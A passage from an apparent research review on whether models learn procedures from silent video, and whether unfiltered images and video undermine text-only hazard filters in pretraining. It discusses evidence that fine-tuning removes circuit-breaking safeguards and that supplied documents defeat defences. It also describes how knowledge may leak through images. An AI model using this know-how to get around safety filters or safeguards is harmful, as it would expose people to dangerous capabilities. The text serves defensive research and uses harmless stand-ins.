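Training on many videos of the same dumpling would help. If each of ten videos has a 27% chance of capturing the wet finger, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. But a single frame of a finger on dough doesn't show what came before or after it, so the model might learn that the step exists without learning where it belongs in the sequence.

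The evidence that more frames help is uneven. In Yang and colleagues' longest test, going from 64 to 768 frames raised video-SALMONN 2+'s score by 4.9 points. Dong and colleagues' gain from 128 frames was one point, or only five questions, though they interpret it as a sign that fine visual detail is critical.

A model can do well on many video benchmarks without being able to follow the order of the steps in a recipe. *TempCore* (Ok and Lee, 2025) tested models on the 32 frames most relevant to each question and on the 32 least relevant. The relevant frames raised accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on long videos and 3.5 points on short ones. Across six benchmarks, only 5.5–31.0% of questions both required the video and depended on which frames the model received.

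### Skills learned from unlabelled video

The experiments discussed so far supply a video at test time. In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to predict the next frame in videos of Go games, with no written rules or moves. The training set had about 400 million board positions drawn as images. The largest model made legal moves 99.7% of the time and chose the best move, as judged by the Go program KataGo, 88.1% of the time. It was rated slightly higher than a version of KataGo tuned to the strength of a 5-dan player, a very strong amateur.

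To achieve this, the researchers compressed the changes over the next few frames into short codes and trained the model to predict those codes too. Without them, a model of the same size still made legal moves 99.6% of the time but found the best move only 58.9% of the time. The model could apparently learn the rules easily from pictures, but it needed a representation focused on what changed to learn strategy.

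Go suits this method unusually well because everything that matters is visible on the board. The videos also showed better moves than ordinary recordings of people playing, because KataGo supplied the best next move for positions from human games. A smaller model trained on the moves people actually made found the best move 34.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% when trained on KataGo's moves. A silent cooking video has the same weakness as the uncorrected games, because nothing in it identifies a clumsy fold as a mistake.

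In *VideoWorld 2*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved to procedures much closer to the dumpling example. They trained a model on about seven hours of video of people folding paper aeroplanes and boats and building figures from blocks. A pretrained video generator handled the appearance of the scene, so the codes could represent the actions. They then gave the model a task instruction and a picture of an unfamiliar desk, and it had to generate a video of the whole procedure.

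For paper folding, a classifier checked seven key steps and counted each one only if all the earlier ones were correct. The model completed all seven in 68.8% of attempts. Four general video generators, trained on the same material plus a written description of every step, completed the first step in most attempts but never reached the fifth. This is good evidence that a model can learn a multi-step manual procedure from video without a written description of the steps.

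The length of the clips that the model compressed into codes made a large difference.

| Frames per clip | Completed all seven folding steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1% |
| 9 | 55.4% |
| 49 | 65.3% |
| 93 | 68.8% |
| 177 | 69.0% |

At 16 frames per second, 93 frames last just under six seconds. Two neighbouring frames show a small hand movement, but a longer clip can show a complete fold. Doubling the length again made almost no difference.

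In both studies, however, the model shows what it has learned by generating images. For Go, a small extra network, trained on examples labelled with moves, converts the predicted frames into moves. The folding model outputs a video. Neither study tests whether the model can describe the rules of Go or the steps for folding a paper boat in words. Models that could draw an invented jersey often couldn't state its number.

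Predicting frames also teaches a model to continue from a picture, such as from a folded wrapper to its pleats. A typed question like "How do you make Ostrel dumplings?" supplies no picture, so the model would have to get from the name to the first step and then work through the rest in words. It might do this by generating a video and describing it, just as some models answered better after drawing a jersey, but neither study tested that.

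### Why typed recall remains unmeasured

None of these studies trains a model on unnarrated video and then measures how well it recalls the procedure when given only typed questions.

Most training on instructional videos also gives the model text. *RECIPE* (2026) rewards a model for plans that match text derived from the narration of 1.2 million videos, and *DenseStep2M* (2026) builds its step descriptions from speech transcripts. Other methods take descriptions from the website wikiHow, according to *Learning Procedural-aware Video Representations through State-Grounded Hierarchy Unfolding* (2025). In computer use, *Video-as-Experience* (2026) notes that systems generally convert tutorials into action sequences or written guides before an agent uses them. A model trained with such text may have learned the steps of a procedure from the text, even if it can write them out.

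Ok and Lee come closest to a before-and-after test. They gave the same video questions to Qwen3-8B and its vision-language version, Qwen3-VL-8B, without giving either a usable picture. The vision-language model scored 1.0 to 2.3 points higher on four benchmarks, or only three to seven questions out of 300, and 8.7 and 13.3 points higher on the other two. Those gains could come from training on the benchmark questions or getting better at multiple choice, as Ok and Lee acknowledge. Many of the questions also ask what happened in a specific clip, such as "Did I drink water?", so they don't test recall of a general procedure.

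### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would need several hundred invented procedures, each with a made-up name and some arbitrary but visible choices. For the dumplings, these could be the number of pleats, the tool that seals the edge, and the order in which the cook brushes on oil, sprinkles seeds and ties on a chive. Questions about order are useful only where common sense doesn't give the answer. A model could work out without the video that the filling goes in before the wrapper is sealed, but the three finishing steps have six possible orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

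Different cooks would film each procedure in different kitchens, with no speech or on-screen text. Researchers would then train copies of the same model on

- the silent videos, each with the correct name as its only text
- the same videos and names, paired wrongly
- written instructions for the same procedures, with no video.

The wrongly paired videos control for general practice with cooking videos and for what the model can work out from its existing knowledge and the wording of the questions. All three copies would get the same practice at answering typed questions about other procedures, because Li and colleagues found that such practice could bring out facts a model had learned by drawing. Qiu and colleagues' formula for the transfer rate would use the copy trained on wrong pairs as the baseline and the copy trained on written instructions as the direct comparison. If the copy trained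 on silent videos correctly answered 40% of typed questions about the visible details, the copy trained on wrong pairs 25%, and the copy trained on written instructions 85%, the transfer rate would be (40 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 25%.

Existing controls for prior knowledge are less suitable. *LEMON* (2026) removes the video, sound and subtitles to see how many questions a model can still answer, which would be a useful check before training. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) makes the model point to the moment in the video that supports each answer, but this works only if the model has the video. *Code2Video* (2025) tells the model to ignore what it already knows about a topic, but it is hard to verify that the model has done so.

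The test should ask for complete instructions as well as answers to separate questions. If errors are independent, a model that recalls each of seven steps correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right in 48% of its recipes. Researchers should also keep a separate score for hidden details, such as steaming time. If the copy trained on silent videos gives the right time more often than the copy trained on wrong pairs, the videos must contain a clue that the researchers missed, such as a kitchen clock.

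If a model fails, two further tests would help explain why. Giving it the video along with the question would show whether it can recognise and describe the steps at all. If the model can generate video, asking it for a video of the named dumpling being made would show whether it had learned the procedure but couldn't put it into words.

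## Whether unfiltered images undermine a text-only hazard filter

A hazard filter, which removes dangerous material from training data, may check only the text and leave the same material in pictures and video. The amount of protection that could be lost this way depends on how well a filter works when a model learns from text alone.

### What filtering achieves without images

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, giving some models all the text and others a filtered version. The filter was meant to remove biological knowledge that stands in for truly dangerous material, and the models were tested for that knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions.

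The filter works in two stages. It first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which leaves about 92% of documents unflagged. A small classifier then scores the flagged documents and removes those above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document.

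The table shows scores in per cent. In the second column, the model could compare the four possible answers. In the third, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Guessing gives 25% in both columns.

| Filter | Comparing the answers | Each answer on its own | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Term list only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
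| Term list, then classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

Filtering brought the score down to about chance when the model couldn't compare the answers, but the model still scored about ten points above chance when it could. Some of that margin may come from skill at spotting likely answers, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set. The researchers had dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, but some shortcuts may have remained.

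Next, they tried to teach the missing knowledge to the finished models by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 relevant papers, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models this knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal vectors for unwanted subjects.

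Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at Anthropic, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the term list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage when the model could compare the answers and all of it when it couldn't. This comparison is rough because the models, filters and questions differ. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

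Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. The classifier that scored best on synthetic test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

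Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Removing medical tokens left their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for removing whole documents. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. But when they flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter considerably weaker.

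*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If the same knowledge also appears in millions of unfiltered images, removing those documents may not be enough to stop a model from learning it.

### What developers disclose about pictures and video

Developers publish little about whether they screen visual data for the same subjects as text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, which learned from text, images, audio and video. Google states that its filtering "may" extend to other modalities, but the summary's examples are pornographic, violent and child-abuse content, and it lists no technical hazards. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions filtering training videos for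 "compliance, safety, and quality metrics" but doesn't specify those metrics.

For Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, NVIDIA reports scanning images for known child-abuse material and screening web images for explicit content. It also mentions rule-based and model-based filters but doesn't say what they target. The model's training data includes instructional videos. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection describes filters for explicit content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs.

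Image collections and filtering pipelines similarly emphasize explicit content. *MONET* (2026) describes an open image collection whose safety filters removed about 2.5 million images, leaving 118.6 million. The detectors and a final manual check both looked for explicit content. *Xuanwu* (2026), a report on a content-moderation model, describes a safety model that screens training data for explicit "and other violating content".

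The disclosures are too brief to prove that developers leave hazardous diagrams in their training data. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* reported that developers of leading models who mentioned filtering for harmful content gave no precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

A visual hazard filter is also harder to build than a text one. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on a moderation model, reports that public image datasets for this purpose are fewer, smaller and narrower than text ones. The model's training set has about 4.5 million multimodal examples and 45.2 million open-source text examples. Its image categories cover explicit content, violence, hate and illegal content. A classifier can often recognise explicit content from its appearance, but a hazardous technical diagram may look almost the same as a harmless one, because the hazard depends on what the diagram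 explains.

### Four things that must all happen

For unfiltered images to undermine a text filter, the pictures must contain the hazardous content, the filter must miss it, training must give the model a reason to store it, and a typed question must retrieve it. The chance that a given fact gets through is

$$P = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{stored} \mid \text{missed}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored})$$

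where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A low value at any step keeps the result low, so it matters which step is weakest for each kind of visual data.

| Step | Page images | Diagrams and photographs | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content shown | Often complete, and in words | Shapes, parts and arrangements | Actions and their order, but few amounts or reasons |
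| Text filter misses it | Yes, unless the developer converts the page to text | Often, if the caption is short or vague | Often, if the title is the only text |
| Training rewards storing it | Strongly if the model predicts the page, weakly if it only reads it | Strongly if the model generates the image, weakly if it only describes it | Plausibly if the model predicts frames |
| Typed question retrieves it | Likely for general knowledge, untested for single facts | Sometimes, mainly for simple details after practice | Untested |

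Page images are the images most likely to undermine a text-only filter, because a printed page can hold a full explanation in the order needed to answer a typed question. Zhang and colleagues' models scored higher on typed science questions after learning to predict page images. A developer can catch hazardous text in page images by converting the pages to text and filtering the result. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using a model to extract the text of books and align it with the figures and photographs. A text filter could check the extracted text, but not the figures.

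A filter that removes an article because of its text can remove the article's diagrams too, but a separate image with a short caption is harder to catch. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* acts only on documents with at least two listed terms, so a ten-word caption that names the subject once would pass. Aerni and colleagues similarly point out that caption-based image filters let through any image whose caption doesn't name the unwanted content.

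More detailed captions have mixed effects. Qwen3-VL's developers used a specialised model to rewrite the captions of web images. A longer caption gives the filter more words to check. But if the filter still misses hazardous content, the model being trained gets that content in text as well as in the image, so it doesn't need to transfer knowledge from images to answer text questions.

The last step is the main obstacle for diagrams and photographs. Models in the image-generation experiments mostly couldn't state what they had learned to draw. SenseNova-U1 could name the shapes of invented badges, but only after practice with questions about other badges. Naming one of five possible shapes is also much simpler than describing a technical diagram, whose meaning depends on how its many parts connect.

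The case is weakest so far for silent video, mostly because nobody has tested it. VideoWorld 2 is evidence that a model can learn a procedure from video and store it, but not that the model can describe the procedure in words.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer, as a harmless test, tries to keep a model from learning Ostrel's cooking. The filter removes 1,000 facts from the text. Of these, 400 also appear on page images, 200 in photographs and diagrams, and 100 in silent video, with no overlap. The other 300 don't appear in any images or video. These numbers are made up, so only the method of calculation applies to real models.

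| Source | Facts shown | Missed by the filter | Stored by the model | Retrieved by a typed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 400 | 360 (90%) | 108 (30%) | 54 (50%) |
| Photographs and diagrams | 200 | 190 (95%) | 38 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Silent video | 100 | 100 (100%) | 10 (10%) | 1 (10%) |

The model can state 59 of the 1,000 facts, 54 of which come from pages. If the developer runs character recognition on the pages and filters the resulting text, so that only 10% of the facts on them get through instead of 90%, the number from pages falls to 6 and the total to 11. With these numbers, checking the pages helps far more than screening every photograph and video, because the later steps are most likely to succeed for facts from pages.

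The example also shows why one typed test could be falsely reassuring. The model has stored 38 facts from photographs but retrieves only 4. If later training raised the retrieval rate from 10% to 50%, the model would retrieve 19 without any new information about Ostrel's cooking.

### Knowledge that surfaces after more training

Knowledge that a model has stored but doesn't state matters most in open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were hard to retrain because they had to learn the missing knowledge from new documents. A multimodal model might already have some of that knowledge in its weights, especially since pictures help prediction more when no text states the same facts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found such a head start for colours and shapes that models had drawn but couldn't name, although its test questions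 included pictures.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data could then become a problem. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered text-only models, presumably because they had no hazardous knowledge to bring out. In Li and colleagues' experiments, though, fine-tuning on practice questions about some badges let a model state facts about other badges that it had learned only by drawing them. If this also happens with hazardous knowledge, a user might retrieve it without having any hazardous data. Those practice questions were very similar to the test questions, so ordinary fine-tuning may have a much weaker effect.

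Rathi and Radford's work suggests that content can also affect a model that is never trained to predict it. They filtered medical tokens in two ways, either keeping them as context but excluding them from the loss, or replacing them with a placeholder. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model needed about four times as many tokens of medical text after the placeholder method as after the other. Having the medical tokens in context apparently made the knowledge easier to learn later.

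Most multimodal training uses images in much the same way, as context for predicting text. But the medical tokens were already words, whereas a model that receives a diagram has to turn it into something that affects later text. The surrounding text may do little to train this ability. The comparison shows that leaving content out of the loss isn't the same as leaving it out of training, but not how large the effect would be for images.

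Aerni and colleagues found that an image-generating model could still produce an unwanted visual concept despite a safeguard trained only on text. Their result concerns the pictures the model produced, so it doesn't show that the model could describe the concept in words when asked a typed question.

### Why the leak may still be small

The strongest evidence against a large leak is that models answer typed questions poorly when they learned the subject from pictures. Aerni and colleagues' models described invented faces only slightly better than chance, even after training to draw each one from its name. Pretraining photographs seldom provide such concentrated training. The portrait experiments did find 62% transfer from descriptions to names, but someone seeking dangerous knowledge would usually start with a name or a goal and ask for details.

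Filtering out the captions that name a subject makes it even harder for a model to answer text questions from images, because the remaining pictures may not be linked to any words that a user would type. The filter can also remove the vocabulary the model would need for its answer. On two medical exams, Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance, and their free-response answers were often incoherent. A model with such a poor grasp of medical language would probably struggle to explain a medical diagram from memory, even if it had stored what the diagram looks like.

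This protection is weaker when pictures contain printed words or when the filter removes only a narrow subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general knowledge, and the stricter filter lowered their scores on general benchmarks by only half a point. A multimodal model trained with the same filter would still learn most of the words it needed to describe an ordinary photograph, and might lack only the rare technical terms.

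A few recovered facts also don't make a usable procedure. In the invented example, a fact on a page has a 13.5% chance of getting through the last three steps. If a recipe needs seven such facts and each gets through independently, the chance that all seven get through is about one in a million.

But independence is a poor assumption for pages, because one page may contain the whole recipe. If the filter misses all seven facts as a group and the model stores them as a group, the combined chance of both is 27%. If the model then has a separate 50% chance of retrieving each fact, the chance of recovering the whole recipe is 0.27 × 0.5⁷, or about one in 470. If it instead has a single 50% chance of retrieving the whole recipe, the chance is 13.5%, or about one in seven. The argument from partial knowledge is therefore much stronger for details scattered across photographs than for complete instructions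 on a page.

A model can also fill some gaps from general knowledge, so tests that score only the missing facts could underestimate how useful its instructions are.

### When the user supplies the image

When the user attaches a page or diagram to the question, the model needs only to read and use it, so neither the text filter nor the transfer of knowledge from training images affects the result much.

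*Deep Ignorance* tested the text version of this situation. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A capable multimodal model could presumably use a photographed abstract in much the same way.

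Such a result would not mean that the training images had undermined the filter. The user already has the information, so the model may add less than it would by recalling something the user couldn't find, though it might still help by translating or explaining the page. To prevent such help, a developer needs safeguards that act when the model is in use, such as refusals. Filtering can help a model learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with a placeholder for medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. They tested questions without supplied documents, so it is unclear whether the refusals would hold when a user attaches one.

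### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the leak directly by training four models from scratch, filtering the text, the images, both or neither. Knot-tying would be a suitable harmless subject because people explain knots in printed manuals, diagrams, photographs and silent videos, and typed questions can cover a single crossing or a complete procedure. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on typed questions about knots, without pictures or web search.

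| | Knot images and video kept | Knot images and video removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knot text kept | $A_{\text{both}}$ | $A_{\text{text}}$ |
| Knot text removed | $A_{\text{images}}$ | $A_{\text{neither}}$ |

The share of the filtered knowledge that the images put back is then

$$\frac{A_{\text{images}} - A_{\text{neither}}}{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{neither}}}$$

which is Qiu and colleagues' transfer rate applied to pretraining. Comparing $A_{\text{images}} - A_{\text{neither}}$ with $A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{text}}$ would show whether images contribute more when the text is missing. The researchers would have to replace removed data with unrelated data of the same kind, so that all four models trained on equal amounts. They would also need separate runs for pages, photographs and video, because a single average could hide a large leak from pages.

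Captions need their own rule, because when the text filter flags one, a developer can either drop the image too or keep it without the caption. Keeping the image tests the filter harder, but dropping it may be closer to what a careful developer would do. Words printed in images also need separate treatment, since the text filter can screen them once the page has gone through character recognition.

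The test should include invented knots as well as real ones, because a sentence that the filter missed could reveal the answer about a real knot. Each model would answer the typed questions before fine-tuning and again after each of three kinds: unrelated text, practice questions about another craft, and small amounts of text about knots. If the images-only model needed far fewer tokens of knot text to reach $A_{\text{text}}$ than the model trained on neither images of knots nor text about them, it would have learned something useful from the images, even if the two had scored the same at first. The first two kinds are needed to tell whether harmless fine-tuning is enough for the model to use that knowledge in answering typed questions.

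The leak may be small, so detecting it would take many questions. The stricter multiple-choice test in *Deep Ignorance* has 868. If two models each score about 30% on it, and their scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a leak of two points could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.65 points. Researchers would also need to repeat the training from different random starting weights.

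None of the studies described so far ran this experiment, though other studies may have, including unpublished work by developers. *Deep Ignorance* lists multimodal models as future work. *More Than Seeing* used unfiltered text and included no questions about particular facts, and the colour experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* had no text-only test.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the image half of the design. They trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then measured how often it produced unsafe pictures, mostly from prompts written to elicit them. Removing every image flagged by a safety classifier lowered the rate from 20.6% to 16.6%. The remaining unsafe pictures suggest that the model could combine harmless elements into unsafe ones, which a filter on individual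 images can't prevent. Fine-tuning the filtered model on entirely safe photographs then raised the rate by 8.7 percentage points, so the benefit of filtering images may be less durable than *Deep Ignorance* found for text.

Their study also suggests that the share of relevant images matters. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate of 20.6% in a collection of about eight million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. A knot experiment that used a small dataset with a high share of knot pictures could therefore exaggerate the leak from a real collection, where such pictures are rare. Varying that share would show how quickly the effect shrinks as knot pictures become rarer.

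A well-funded research group could afford this experiment. Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s, so four text-only runs of that size would take about 62,500. Images and video would add to this, as would the separate runs for pages, photographs and video. Rathi and Radford found clear effects of filtering in models about a quarter of that size, so a first version could use smaller models and need much less processor time.
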